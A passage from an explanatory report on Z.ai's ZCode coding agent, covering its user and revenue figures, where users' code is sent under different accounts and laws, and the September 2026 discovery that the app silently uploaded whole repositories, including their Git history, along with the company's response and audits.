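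Management is more optimistic, estimating that if Z.ai invested 30 billion yuan in computing and used 60 percent of it to serve customers, it could take in 40 billion yuan a year, with a gross margin on serving of up to 80 percent. This assumes that the chips are always busy and that everybody pays full price. Coding Plan subscribers who use most of their allowance pay far less than full price, so Z.ai does best from those who leave part of it unused. Goal Mode and scripted workflows help attract users to ZCode, but they also make unused allowance less likely and can make those users expensive to serve.

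Investors had become less confident even before the uploads came to light. In July, they paid 1,588 Hong Kong dollars for each new share. On September 16, two days before the discovery, the price closed at 720.

### What the user numbers count

Z.ai announced on August 11 that ZCode had passed one million users. By mid-September it had two million, according to a note from the broker Soochow Securities cited by Caijing. Z.ai gave analysts the same figure on September 16, so the note probably isn't independent confirmation.

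The company hasn't said what it counts as a user. If it means registered accounts, the total includes people who tried the application once, and it can never fall. Some of the first million may date from before July, because ZCode had been available since December. The launch offers also gave people a reason to open an account even if they didn't plan to keep using ZCode. The figure of two million is good evidence that ZCode became well known very quickly, but it doesn't show how many people rely on it.

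Any later user total would be even harder to interpret, because Z.ai's compensation for the upload dispute also gave people a strong incentive to sign up or return. Z.ai offered all ZCode users 100,000 packages of 100 million tokens every day from September 28 to October 7, according to National Business Daily's *智谱ZCode再公布新补偿方案* (2026). Paying customers, including former ones who came back within a month, received eight cards for resetting their quotas.

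Z.ai doesn't appear to have announced a new ZCode total since then, but it has continued to report growth on its model platform, where customers access GLM over the internet. Yicai's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万* (2026) reports that the platform had 10 million developers in November.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Over 242,000 | Paying Coding Plan developers, in any tool | CnTechPost |
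| June 30 | Over 5.8 million | Users of the model platform | Interim results |
| August 11 | Over 1 million | ZCode users | Securities Times |
| August 31 | Over 7.4 million | Users of the model platform | Interim results |
| September 16 | Over 2 million | ZCode users | 李 |
| November 17 | Over 10 million | Developers on the model platform | Yicai |

The platform gained about 800,000 users a month in July and August, then about a million a month until mid-November. So the uploads didn't stop people from signing up for GLM, even though some companies banned ZCode. But platform users don't necessarily install ZCode, and their accounts may be unpaid or inactive.

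### How many people pay?

Z.ai has published only one count of paying Coding Plan developers, the March figure of 242,000, which predates the international launch. It includes everyone who bought the plan, even those who used it in Claude Code. The number of daily active paying customers on the platform rose 603 percent from the start of the year to the end of August, but Z.ai gave only the percentage.

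A rough calculation suggests that subscriptions were still a small part of the business in the spring. If all 242,000 subscribers had paid $10 a month, the price of Lite in March, they would have brought in about $15 million over six months, compared with Z.ai's total revenue of about $142 million for the first half. The true amount could be higher, because some people had larger plans, or lower, because of discounts. The interim results also suggest this, since Z.ai recorded about a tenth of its revenue over time, as companies normally do for subscriptions, and the rest at the moment of sale or use.

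Use of the Coding Plan also grew more slowly than use of the platform as a whole. Calls through the plan increased more than 23 times between the start of the year and the end of August, while total tokens on the platform increased more than 40 times. Rationing is an obvious reason. Still, most of Z.ai's growth in that period seems to have come from customers who pay by the token, such as companies that build GLM into their own products.

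It is unclear from this evidence whether giving ZCode away has paid off. The half-year accounts end on June 30, the day before the launch, and don't separate ZCode or the Coding Plan from the rest of the platform. Annual recurring revenue rose from a reported $1 billion in July to $1.8 billion in September, but during those weeks Z.ai also promoted ZCode, reopened the plan, released two models and charged higher prices, so we can't tell how much ZCode contributed. Z.ai must have a count of ZCode users who go on to buy a plan, which would answer the question.

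### Public contributions made with ZCode

Pull requests on GitHub provide some evidence of ZCode's use that doesn't come from Z.ai. A pull request is a proposed change that others can examine before somebody merges it into a project, and some agents leave a mark on the ones they help to write. By November 22, Amplifying.ai had counted 2,119 pull requests with ZCode's mark, which put ZCode tenth among the 47 agents in its index.

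This number is tiny next to two million users, but it doesn't show that almost nobody uses ZCode. Most commercial code is private, and many people work alone and save changes directly, without a pull request, or submit the agent's work under their own names with no mark. The count is therefore a minimum, though it may include mistakes, because the mark is only a statement in the pull request and nobody has verified that ZCode did the work.

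A few enthusiasts account for much of the activity. In a recent sample, 115 people had opened 432 pull requests, nearly four each. Despite the English-language publicity in July, about 64 percent of the pull-request authors whose location Amplifying.ai could classify were in China, with the United Kingdom next at 9 percent. The true Chinese share may be higher, since Chinese companies are less likely to keep their work on an American site.

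Project owners merged 920 of the 1,096 pull requests submitted between September 21 and November 15, or 83.9 percent. That rate is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because only 6.3 percent of the merged requests had any review recorded on GitHub, even an automated one. In a sample of 120 from August, half were merged within 20 minutes. The median time to merge was about 11 minutes for those without a review and just over an hour for those that a person had reviewed.

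The merge rate shows that people usually keep what ZCode produces, but it doesn't show that the code is correct. Someone who asks ZCode for a change in a personal project, opens a pull request and accepts it ten minutes later adds to the rate whether they tested the change carefully or not at all.

A different sample is more reassuring. Humans reviewed 25 percent of its merged requests overall and 31.6 percent of those in projects that belong to a company or have at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). About 61 percent of sampled merged requests changed a test file, which is a good sign, although an agent can write tests that check very little. Some of the work is clearly substantial. In a project called colibri, the owner merged a faster method for selecting the most relevant entries in a model's attention step. Another accepted change translated the interface of a project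 called wordcraft into Brazilian Portuguese.

Public use of ZCode apparently more than doubled after the uploads became known. If the 1,096 requests belong to the same count as the total, people opened only about 850 in the 15 weeks before September 21, or 57 a week. They opened an average of 137 a week over the next eight weeks, and 169 in the week ending November 22. Free tokens, GLM-5.3 and new features probably all helped, and a change in how ZCode marks its work could also have raised the count. Most of this sample is hobbyists and open-source developers, and there is no sign that they left. They had less to lose than a company with private code, since anyone could already read their code.

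## Where does a user's code go in ordinary use?

ZCode runs on the user's computer, but the language model usually runs elsewhere, so the code the agent reads goes to whoever operates the model. For most people outside China, that is a Singapore company in Z.ai's group. Users can choose another provider or run an open-weight model themselves, although running one requires expensive hardware.

### What leaves the computer

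Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a login page. The agent searches the project on the user's disk and opens the page, the code that checks passwords and a test file. It then runs the test. The harness sends the model the text of the three files, the test's output, the user's message and the standing instructions in `AGENTS.md`. The project's other files stay on the disk unless the agent opens them. If the agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the password goes to the model's operator too.

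虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026) contrasts reading on demand with two other common designs. In one, the tool indexes the whole repository for search, which can involve uploading every file once, as Cursor did. In the other, the agent works on a complete copy of the repository in the cloud. Reading on demand normally sends the least code, though a long task can still expose a large part of a project. The repository uploads discovered in September were separate from reading on demand.

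The destination depends on the account or model the user has connected. BigModel is Zhipu's platform for developers in mainland China.

| Arrangement | Who receives the code | Contract for the model | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai account | Jingsheng Hengxing Technology, possibly with affiliates | Z.ai's terms, under Singapore law | Generally Singapore |
| BigModel account | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | BigModel's user agreement | Presumably mainland China |
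| Another provider's key | That provider, plus any intermediary | The provider's own terms | Depends on the provider |
| Self-hosted open weights | Whoever runs the server | The model's licence, plus a hosting contract if the server is rented | Wherever the server is |

### With a Z.ai account

People who sign up with Z.ai contract with Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., which is registered in Singapore. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) send disputes to arbitration there and limit the company's liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. For a Lite subscriber paying the list price, the limit is $108, which would cover little of a business's loss if a trade secret got out.

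Z.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) names Singapore as the usual place of processing but allows transfers to affiliates and contractors in other countries. Zhipu, the parent company, is in Beijing, so servers in Singapore don't rule out access from China.

Z.ai's terms for individuals and API customers are very different. Z.ai may store individuals' prompts and the model's answers and use them to develop its AI, unless they are personal data, which most source code isn't. Individuals also grant Z.ai a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use this content. Z.ai keeps what they enter for as long as they have an account, and its error logs may include any content present when an error occurred.

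Z.ai promises businesses and developers who use its API that it won't use their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. In a data-processing addendum, it also promises not to save that content on its servers.

It is unclear which terms cover someone using the GLM Coding Plan in ZCode. The plan's *Subscription Terms* license it to one "individual natural person" and forbid general API access, which suggests that the terms for individuals apply. But the subscriber is also a developer whose requests reach the model through an API. Until Z.ai settles the question in writing, it is safer to assume the weaker protection applies. An employer also shouldn't rely on a worker's personal plan, because the subscriber isn't allowed to let an organization use the quota.

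ZCode may give users more protection against training on their data than Z.ai's general terms do. 虎嗅网 reports that, according to Z.ai, the application's "data optimization" program is off by default. ferstar, the developer who discovered the uploads, found that a switch labeled "experience optimization" in version 3.12.3 controlled whether Z.ai could train on a user's data. This setting is worth checking, but a promise not to train on code doesn't rule out storing it.

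The application may also come with a separate contract. Taiyuan Chengming Technology, a Chinese company that complained to Zhipu about the uploads, wrote that its ZCode service agreement was with the Beijing company, while some of the application's requests went to a Singapore entity. It asked Zhipu who was processing the data and where. A business should get the same answers before giving ZCode access to private code.

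### With a BigModel account

BigModel customers contract directly with the Beijing company, according to BigModel's user agreement, *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024). Programs send requests to an address at bigmodel.cn. The company that receives the code is under Chinese jurisdiction, though the Chinese address doesn't prove where the servers are.

BigModel's *创建批处理任务*, a page of instructions for developers, links to terms and a privacy policy on the Z.ai website. It is therefore unclear whether Z.ai's promises to API customers also apply to BigModel customers in mainland China. The agreement a customer accepted at registration, and any separate written contract, should determine whether they do.

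### The "no retention of content" option

On September 20, two days after apologizing for the uploads, Zhipu announced a stricter privacy option for its model platform. 澎湃新闻's *AI学会偷代码？* (2026) reports that any user can apply through the platform's console. Once the option takes effect, Zhipu will use prompts and answers only to complete the request and won't store them. Zhipu decides when the option starts and what it covers when it confirms the application, so a Coding Plan subscriber would need to check that the confirmation includes requests from ZCode.

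The option leaves out three kinds of data:

- **Batch jobs.** A customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, so the platform has to store them in the meantime.
- **Stored files.** The File API exists to keep files on the platform for later use.
- **Legal and abuse holds.** Zhipu may keep data for 30 days or longer if the law requires it or if it is investigating suspected misuse.

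An ordinary ZCode conversation doesn't need the first two, but the third could affect anyone. Zhipu's description is also unclear about cached prompts. ZCode relies heavily on caching, and Zhipu may not count a short-lived cache as storage.

China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) calls the option one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese model provider. The option improves privacy for customers whose content Zhipu would otherwise keep. But it is hard to reconcile with the addendum, in which Z.ai had already promised API customers that it stored none of their content. The option may be meant mainly for BigModel, or the earlier promise may have been too broad.

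The option also wasn't available when Zhipu announced it. 凤凰网科技's *智谱MaaS平台上线数据内容不留存机制，用户可申请开通* (2026) describes it as launched in the headline but as coming soon in the article. Users can't assume it is active until Zhipu has confirmed it for their account.

### With another provider's key

If a user connects an Anthropic or OpenAI key, their code goes to that company instead, under the terms of that account. If they use an intermediary such as OpenRouter, both the intermediary and the company hosting the model handle the request. Because Z.ai has published ZCode's source code, a programmer can check whether requests go straight to the chosen provider. A network monitor can be used to check this for the installed version.

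If a user switches to an American provider, that provider may still keep the code. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic kept data for 30 days when business customers used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention but still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*. Anthropic's terms also depend on the type of account, with commercial terms for API customers and consumer terms for people on Free, Pro and Max plans.

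Changing the main model may not redirect all requests, because Z.ai's MCP servers for web search and image reading still send theirs to Z.ai. Someone who wants to avoid the company has to turn those servers off too.

### When instructions come through a chat app

The Bot Channel also sends the user's instructions and the agent's replies through a chat company: Tencent for WeChat, ByteDance for Feishu, and Telegram for its own app. Conversations with bots in these apps aren't end-to-end encrypted, so the chat company can technically read them. Telegram does have end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", but they don't support bots.

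The agent still works on the desktop and sends code to the model from there, so the repository doesn't have to pass through the chat app. But an error message or a few lines of code in the agent's reply would pass through the app and stay in the chat history, where every member of a group chat could read them. For private projects, it is safer to use the chat for short instructions and status reports and to read the code on the computer.

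### What Chinese law allows the state to request

People who worry about Chinese AI services usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and the law doesn't require them to get a court order first. It doesn't give the government a standing connection to every company's servers. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to help reaches, partly because Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights.

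The Data Security Law of 2021 deals more directly with data. Article 35 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", but these take place within the government. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give these agencies technical support.

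Zhipu is subject to all three laws. How they would apply to code held by the Singapore company is less certain and would depend largely on whether staff in Beijing can access it. Z.ai promises to tell API customers about a binding law enforcement request unless the law prohibits it, and the secrecy duty in Article 7 could prohibit it. Zhipu is not known to have handed over a customer's code, but this is only mildly reassuring because the customer might not have been told.

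American providers can also receive secret demands for data, and under the CLOUD Act a US warrant can cover data they store abroad. But their customers get more protection from the courts, since a judge normally has to approve a warrant for content and the provider can challenge it.

### China's rules on sending data abroad

China's data export rules mostly concern Chinese companies whose data leaves the country, such as a mainland business whose ZCode requests go to Singapore. They don't stop foreign code from entering China.

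The Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2024 rules require a company to pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. A company may assume that its data isn't in this category unless the authorities have said that it is, either directly to the company or in a public notice, so most commercial code can leave China without an assessment.

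An ordinary company can send non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a calendar year without formal export procedures. For 100,000 to one million people, it needs a standard contract or a certification, and above that it needs a security assessment. The limits are much lower for sensitive information such as medical records. Code for a login page would rarely reach these limits, but a test database of 200,000 real customers would exceed the 100,000-person limit if the agent read all of it and sent it to Singapore.

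### What the US Entity List forbids

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several related companies to its Entity List in January 2025, saying their AI research supported China's military modernization. Anyone sending these companies goods, software or technology covered by the US Export Administration Regulations now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse.

The listing restricts what people may send to Zhipu. It doesn't by itself prohibit Americans from downloading ZCode, paying for a subscription or running GLM's open weights. But prompts contain code, and the regulations cover most unpublished American source code, even for ordinary business software. So sending such code to the Beijing company could count as an export that needs a licence. Published open-source code is generally exempt, and a German company's own code usually falls outside the rules unless it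 contains enough controlled American technology.

The Singapore company is a separate legal entity, and a listing doesn't automatically cover a subsidiary. In September 2025, the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended that rule until November 9, 2026. American businesses would need to check whether the rule is in force again and who owns the Singapore company.

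Z.ai puts this risk on the customer. Its terms prohibit users in the United States from processing software or technical data "subject to" the export regulations. Read literally, the clause rules out nearly all private American code, which is most of what a professional would want a coding agent for. Z.ai may have intended to exclude only military and other sensitive technology, but the clause is much broader. An American company should get legal advice before it connects ZCode to Z.ai's servers.

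### Is self-hosting practical?

Running an open-weight model on a private server keeps prompts away from Z.ai and every other model provider. GLM-5.2 needs a data-center server. One with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 8-bit version's 744 gigabytes of parameters and for users' conversations. Eight of the older H100 chips have 640 gigabytes, so that version wouldn't fit. GLM-5.3 needs about the same space.

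An eight-chip H200 server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting one at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. That is roughly 100 times the price of the Max plan, but it comes to $350 each when split among 50 programmers. Self-hosting is realistic for a bank or a large software company but makes little sense for one person.

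GLM-5.3-Flash is easier to run. In 8-bit form it needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, which fits on four H200 chips. Compressing the parameters to four bits would reduce quality somewhat, but the model would then need only about 160 gigabytes and fit on a high-end desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of shared memory. Such a computer would be slow to read a large project. If it performed 30 trillion operations per second, it would need at least two minutes to process 100,000 tokens before it began to respond. Caching would shorten later steps.

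For smaller companies, a cheaper alternative is to rent GLM from a host they already trust. Cloudflare, for example, offers GLM-5.2, according to Dataconomy. The code then goes to the host instead of Z.ai, so the host's retention terms and location need the same scrutiny.

ZCode also contacts Z.ai for functions such as account login, even when the model is self-hosted. A company with strict requirements can use a firewall to restrict ZCode to connections with the company's own model server. Some features will then stop working, and staff will have to install updates by hand.

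## What did ZCode upload from users' computers without asking?

Until September 2026, ZCode packaged users' whole projects in the background, including the Git history, and tried to upload them to Alibaba Cloud storage. It did this whenever the user was logged in, and neither of the app's two privacy switches stopped it. Some of the packages reached the server. Z.ai apologised and removed the feature within about a day of the discovery. But it hasn't disclosed how many people the uploads affected, and the audits it commissioned reveal little about what happened to the data beforehand.

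### A 313 MB file on a small laptop

The developer ferstar found the uploads by accident. He was a paying customer and had recommended ZCode to other programmers in a chat group on the evening of September 17, 虎嗅网 reports. The next day, while clearing space on a MacBook Air with only 256 GB of storage, he noticed that ZCode's hidden folder, `~/.zcode`, took up more than 700 MB. About 257 MB of that was conversation records and logs, and 130 MB was the program and the software it needs. Most of the rest was a single encrypted 313 MB file in a folder called `checkpoints`.

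A status record showed that ZCode had made the file by scanning a commercial project that ferstar had open, leaving out a folder of downloaded libraries, and packing the remaining 345 MB into a full snapshot. It had then tried to upload the snapshot 564 times and failed each time, apparently because the file was too large. ferstar checked his router's connection records and found that the data had never left his local network. When he deleted the file, ZCode made a new one about half an hour later, and the count of failures rose to 565.

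ZCode never managed to upload the best-known file in the affair, although some coverage reports that it did. The summary line of *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) describes the file as uploaded, but the article itself correctly describes it as waiting to be sent.

ZCode did upload a much smaller snapshot, from a public repository with 538 files, and its own records showed that the server had accepted it. According to 氪研社's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026), ferstar chose this repository as a test after finding the large file. The encrypted package was only about 15 KB, or less than 30 bytes per file, which is barely enough for a list of file names. It may have contained only the changes since an earlier snapshot. The test therefore proves that the upload channel worked, but not that ZCode had uploaded a complete project.

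ferstar published his investigation on September 18 under the title 扒一扒ZCode静默上传全量Git历史的骚操作, roughly "A look at ZCode's trick of silently uploading your full Git history". He also posted questions in Z.ai's feedback repository on GitHub. He wanted to know why a feature for restoring checkpoints needed the complete Git history, and why users couldn't open files made from their own code.

### The route to Alibaba Cloud

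To find out where the file was going, ferstar unpacked the desktop application and read its code. An upload worked like this:

1. ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission. The server replied with a temporary credential, a storage location, a size limit and an encryption key.
2. ZCode compressed the project into one file on the user's computer and encrypted it.
3. It sent the encrypted file straight to Alibaba Cloud's Object Storage Service, bypassing Z.ai's own servers.
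4. Alibaba Cloud notified Z.ai, whose server registered the upload.

ZCode encrypted the project with AES, a fast method that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It then encrypted that key with RSA, using a public key that Z.ai's server had supplied. Only the matching private key, which stayed on the server's side, could decrypt it. Once ZCode had finished, neither ferstar nor the application on his computer could open the file.

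The encryption protected the project from anyone who intercepted the upload, but not from Z.ai. The application on the user's computer couldn't read the encrypted file, so it is hard to believe that the file was meant for restoring an earlier version there. According to DoNews, ferstar compared it with Apple's Time Machine, a backup program that leaves the key with the user.

ZCode took snapshots before the user's messages to the agent and again when a task finished, and ferstar counted as many as 62 snapshot events in one session. According to 投中网's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), another developer, Feng Ruohang, found that ZCode requested an upload credential before every message and uploaded only if the server granted one. Z.ai could therefore start or stop the collection from its own server, without changing anything on users' computers. Every upload also began with a request from a logged-in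 account, so Z.ai should have been able to list the people affected.

### Old passwords in the Git history

Nobody outside Z.ai could open the package, but ZCode had left an unencrypted list of its contents. ferstar analysed one of these lists, which covered 42,411 files. Git data made up 86.6 percent of the total size.

| Part of the snapshot | Share of the data | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
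| Git LFS cache | 56.8% | Large files, such as videos or datasets, that Git stores separately |
| Git objects | 29.6% | The contents of saved versions, old and new |
| Git logs | 0.2% | A record of local operations, including work the user discarded |
| Current source code and documents | 13.4% | The files the user sees in the project folder |

If the same shares apply to the 345 MB commercial project, about 299 MB of it was Git data and 46 MB was the current code and documents.

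The old versions can include passwords that programmers have since deleted, because Git keeps the earlier files. They may also contain the addresses of internal servers, as well as branches the programmers have never shared with colleagues.

ZCode had filters to keep out files larger than 1 MB and secret files, such as those ending in `.pem` or `.key`. But 投中网 reports that it checked for the Git folder first and let everything in it through. The filter for secret files wouldn't have worked well there anyway, because Git compresses old files and stores them under codes calculated from their contents instead of their original names. Leaving out the whole Git folder would have been simple and much more effective.

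Anyone who used an older version of ZCode on a private project should replace every password and key that was ever in the project's Git history. Deleting them from Git now won't delete them from any copy that somebody else may already have.

### Two switches that controlled something else

ZCode still packed the project and tried to upload it when the two settings that looked relevant were switched off. "Experience optimization" only covered training, and "Repository snapshot index" only controlled whether the server would build a searchable index of a snapshot it had already received.

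The part of ZCode that made the snapshots started with the application and required only a valid login. ferstar found one way to stop it, by blocking all writes to the `checkpoints` folder in the operating system, according to 心智观察所's *程序员亲历智谱ZCode事件* (2026). Few users would have thought of that, even if they had known about the uploads.

Users couldn't have learned about the uploads from the privacy policy either. It covered text, files and code that users submitted "through conversation", which doesn't describe a background copy of an entire project. Z.ai had also promised in it to notify users separately and ask for consent if a new feature collected information for an unrelated purpose.

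### How many uploads succeeded?

ferstar showed what ZCode was trying to do, but most of the evidence for successful uploads of private code comes from other people. Feng repeated the investigation on his own Mac, where ZCode had kept snapshot records for four projects. At least one record carried a mark that ZCode adds only after the server confirms receipt, 投中网 reports. Stan, citing Feng's own post, puts the number of uploaded files at three or more. Some Windows users found the same folders and status records on their computers.

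The largest claim that includes a figure comes from Taiyuan Chengming Technology, which makes office software for businesses. A representative named Wang told 红星资本局 that ZCode had uploaded six workspaces containing 34,549 files, about 425 MB in all (*智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复*, 2026). In its letter to Z.ai, the company mentioned complete source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information.

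This seems to conflict with ferstar's experience. The largest of Chengming's workspaces held 410 MB, according to 氪研社, yet ferstar's 313 MB package apparently failed because of its size. Z.ai's server may have set different limits for different accounts, or Chengming may have counted what ZCode packed rather than what the server accepted. Outsiders could settle this from Z.ai's logs, but the company hasn't published enough of them.

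Another business customer, whom 氪研社 calls Zhang Nan, said the uploads included code and server credentials from his company's projects. The company had used ZCode with nine private repositories and four products already in service. His claim also lacks independent confirmation. Z.ai has said only that the problem affected "some users", without saying how many repositories or which versions were involved, or how long the uploads went on.

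### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai admitted the uploads at 17:44 on September 18, in a message to its user group on Feishu. It blamed a feature called code repository indexing. The company said the feature was meant to build an index on the user's computer for restoring sessions, undoing changes and producing Repo Wiki pages. Z.ai generated those pages in the cloud, which could trigger an upload of repository data. The company said the feature had been on by default after its launch, that it had destroyed the data as soon as each page was ready, and that it had already fixed the problem. It gave all users one extra refill of their weekly quota. Three days later it added that it had never used the data to train a model.

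The message confirmed that ZCode had uploaded repositories without asking. But Repo Wiki explains only part of what ferstar found. One of the triggers in the code was connected with updating the wiki, but ZCode also took snapshots before ordinary messages. DoNews found that Z.ai's documentation described Repo Wiki as not reading the Git folder. If Repo Wiki didn't need the Git history, it can't explain why that history took up most of the package.

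Restoring sessions and undoing changes don't require an upload either. Cursor, for example, keeps its checkpoints on the user's computer and saves only the files the agent has changed, according to 虎嗅网.

The phrase "on by default" is also a little misleading, because it suggests that users could have turned the uploads off. Z.ai said it destroyed the data immediately after generating a wiki page, but it didn't say what it did with a snapshot that arrived after an ordinary message, when there may have been no page to generate.

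Z.ai had been working on the uploads as a normal feature. Its release notes for version 3.12.2, dated September 16, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads". 投中网 reports that the entry disappeared from the public notes after the affair began. Stan makes a similar point about the apology, in which Z.ai described the uploads as something it had built rather than a malfunction.

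Many users suspected that Z.ai wanted their code for training. 投中网 explains why the data would be valuable. A project's history shows how programmers change code and often why. Snapshots taken before each message, together with a record of whether the user later undid the agent's work, would show which edits had succeeded. Private projects would also make good tests, because no model has seen them.

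However, a company deliberately collecting training data would have little use for hundreds of megabytes of cached large files, and would do better to extract the messages and edits. 投中网 concludes that an aggressive product decision and lazy engineering fit the evidence better than a plan to collect code. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is an inference from the contents of the packages.

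### When did the uploads stop?

Version 3.14.0, released on September 19, removed the upload code and Repo Wiki, so the architecture guides described earlier are unavailable from that version on, unless Z.ai has since restored the feature. ferstar examined the new version and found that the upload component no longer started and that checkpoints stayed on the computer. The server address that used to issue upload credentials now returned a "not found" error. When he ran the new version, he saw no scan of the whole project, no encrypted package and no upload. He had reason to be suspicious of Z.ai, so his result is good evidence that ZCode no longer uploads projects this way.

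Chengming questioned whether the earlier fix had worked, because it had detected an upload early on September 18 despite having version 3.12.3, dated September 16. Z.ai apologized late that afternoon, after the upload Chengming detected, although Caijing describes uploads like this as continuing after the apology. Z.ai could therefore have fixed the problem later that day. It may have first stopped the uploads from its server, by refusing to issue credentials, and then removed the code the next day. This would explain how it could call the problem fixed on September 18, when the version on people's computers still contained the upload code.

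### What can a deleted storage bucket prove?

Z.ai invited the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese cybersecurity company, to check its work. The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported their findings on September 21.

| | CAICT | NSFOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The bucket `zcode-prod` contained no data | Z.ai had deleted all the data in the bucket and the bucket itself |
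| ZCode 3.14.0 | Z.ai had removed Repo Wiki and cut the route for making and uploading snapshots | Z.ai had removed Repo Wiki, and the reviewers found no function that could trigger a snapshot or send files out |

The findings about the application match ferstar's own test. The findings about storage are much less informative, because an empty bucket only proves that it held no files when it was checked. It doesn't show when Z.ai removed the files or whether anyone copied them first.

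If Repo Wiki worked as Z.ai described, readable copies must also have existed outside the bucket, at least briefly, because Z.ai's system had to fetch and decrypt the file before a model could write a guide to the project. Neither auditor's published findings mention those copies, the finished wiki pages or any backups. DoNews also reports that ZCode kept connections open to two Alibaba storage nodes. Both may have led to the same bucket, but a full audit would have to confirm that.

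Z.ai's records could be more useful than an empty bucket because they could show whose projects arrived, how long they stayed and who opened them. Cloud storage services can log each time a file is read, if the customer has turned logging on. Z.ai's server should have had data on which accounts received upload credentials, and it may have recorded when the private key was in use. By September 24, Z.ai hadn't published the full audit reports or disclosed whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026).

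Deleting the bucket may have made these questions harder to answer. Z.ai had a good reason to act quickly, since users wanted their data gone, but if it kept no inventory of the files, it also destroyed evidence of what had been there. The published findings don't include an inventory or anything about training, so only the company's own statement supports the claim that it never trained on the code.

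### How complete is the published code?

On September 21, Z.ai published ZCode's code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence. By mid-November the repository had 8,638 stars and other programmers had made 2,695 copies of it to work on, according to Dragos.

Amplifying.ai's outdated entry lists no public repository for ZCode, but it is still partly right to call ZCode proprietary. Caijing reports that developers found Z.ai hadn't open-sourced everything and still kept a closed version alongside the open one. If most people install the closed version, the public code shows them only part of what runs on their computers. To confirm that an installer matches the public code, a programmer would need to build the application from that code and get an identical result, which isn't possible if some of the code is missing.

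Z.ai also left out the Git history when it published the code, as ferstar pointed out (Stan, 2026, *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*). That history would show when Z.ai added the uploads and how it changed the filters. Companies often take this sensible precaution because old versions may contain passwords or internal addresses, a risk that ZCode had also created for its users.

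People who still have version 3.12.3 can unpack it and study the old upload code, as ferstar did. They can't inspect Z.ai's server, which handled the credentials and held the private key. They can use the public code to check how the current application behaves, but not to find out what happened to the projects that Z.ai received.

### Refunds, letters and a denial

Nearly 400 developers joined several groups to seek redress, according to 氪研社, which cites the magazine China Newsweek. Some wanted refunds, while others mainly wanted to know whether their code had reached the server. The businesses among them were collecting evidence and sending Z.ai formal letters.

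Chengming published its letter on the evening of September 19. It made 12 demands and set a deadline of October 10 for a written reply. DoNews lists the demands, which include these:

- deletion of all the uploaded data, backups and anything derived from them, with proof
- an account of where the data went and whether Z.ai shared it, trained on it or sent it abroad
- full logs of who had viewed, downloaded or exported the data
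- an explanation of how Z.ai kept the private key

Chengming's customers were also pressing it to say whether their information had left the company. Wang said the company had replaced all its credentials and was still calculating its losses. Chengming is tiny, with registered capital of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and was founded only in April. The best-documented corporate case therefore comes from a business with few resources to prove its complaint, though that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

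When 红星资本局 asked about the letter, Z.ai staff called it "untrue information". Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026) also reports that Z.ai rejected the company's allegations. Z.ai didn't specify which ones it disputed. It had already admitted the uploads and the default setting, so the denial only makes sense if it concerns details such as the amount of data, its contents or the timing. Wang said that Z.ai had contacted his company and was arranging talks, but he hadn't received a written reply by September 20.

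If Chengming went to court, it could cite China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires companies to explain clearly what they will collect, obtain informed consent and take no more than they need. It could also argue, as DoNews points out, that an employee who accepts ZCode's terms has no authority to give away an employer's trade secrets. The evidence would probably be the weakest part of its case, because Z.ai holds most of the records that could prove an upload and show what Z.ai did with it.

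It is unclear whether Z.ai answered by October 10, whether Chengming or Zhang's company sued, or whether a regulator opened an investigation. Z.ai offered users more compensation, including free tokens and quota refills, until early October. This may satisfy users who were thinking of cancelling, but it doesn't help businesses find out where their code went.

### Company bans and the share price

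Some companies stopped using ZCode immediately. Caijing, citing the Economic Observer, reports that the founder of one small firm banned all his staff from using ZCode after the discovery. The firm had moved its main work from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3 in August, and AI wrote about 80 percent of its code. A user of another company's systems wrote that the company had blocked ZCode and temporarily stopped using the cloud provider that received the uploads. The chief scientist of an AI company found no leak of his own data but planned to run more models on his own computer.

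These are individual cases, and nobody has published a count of companies that banned ZCode. But they show that the damage could extend to GLM itself. A firm that bans ZCode can still use GLM in Claude Code, but it may stop using the model too if it no longer trusts Z.ai.

Investors were less alarmed. On September 21, the first trading day after the apology, Z.ai's shares fell more than 5 percent in the morning but closed up 1.79 percent at 794 Hong Kong dollars, about 10 percent above their close on September 16, before the discovery. Z.ai also announced the audits and the code release on September 21, which may have helped, although one day's trading is a poor measure of how much trust Z.ai lost.

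### The same problem in Grok Build

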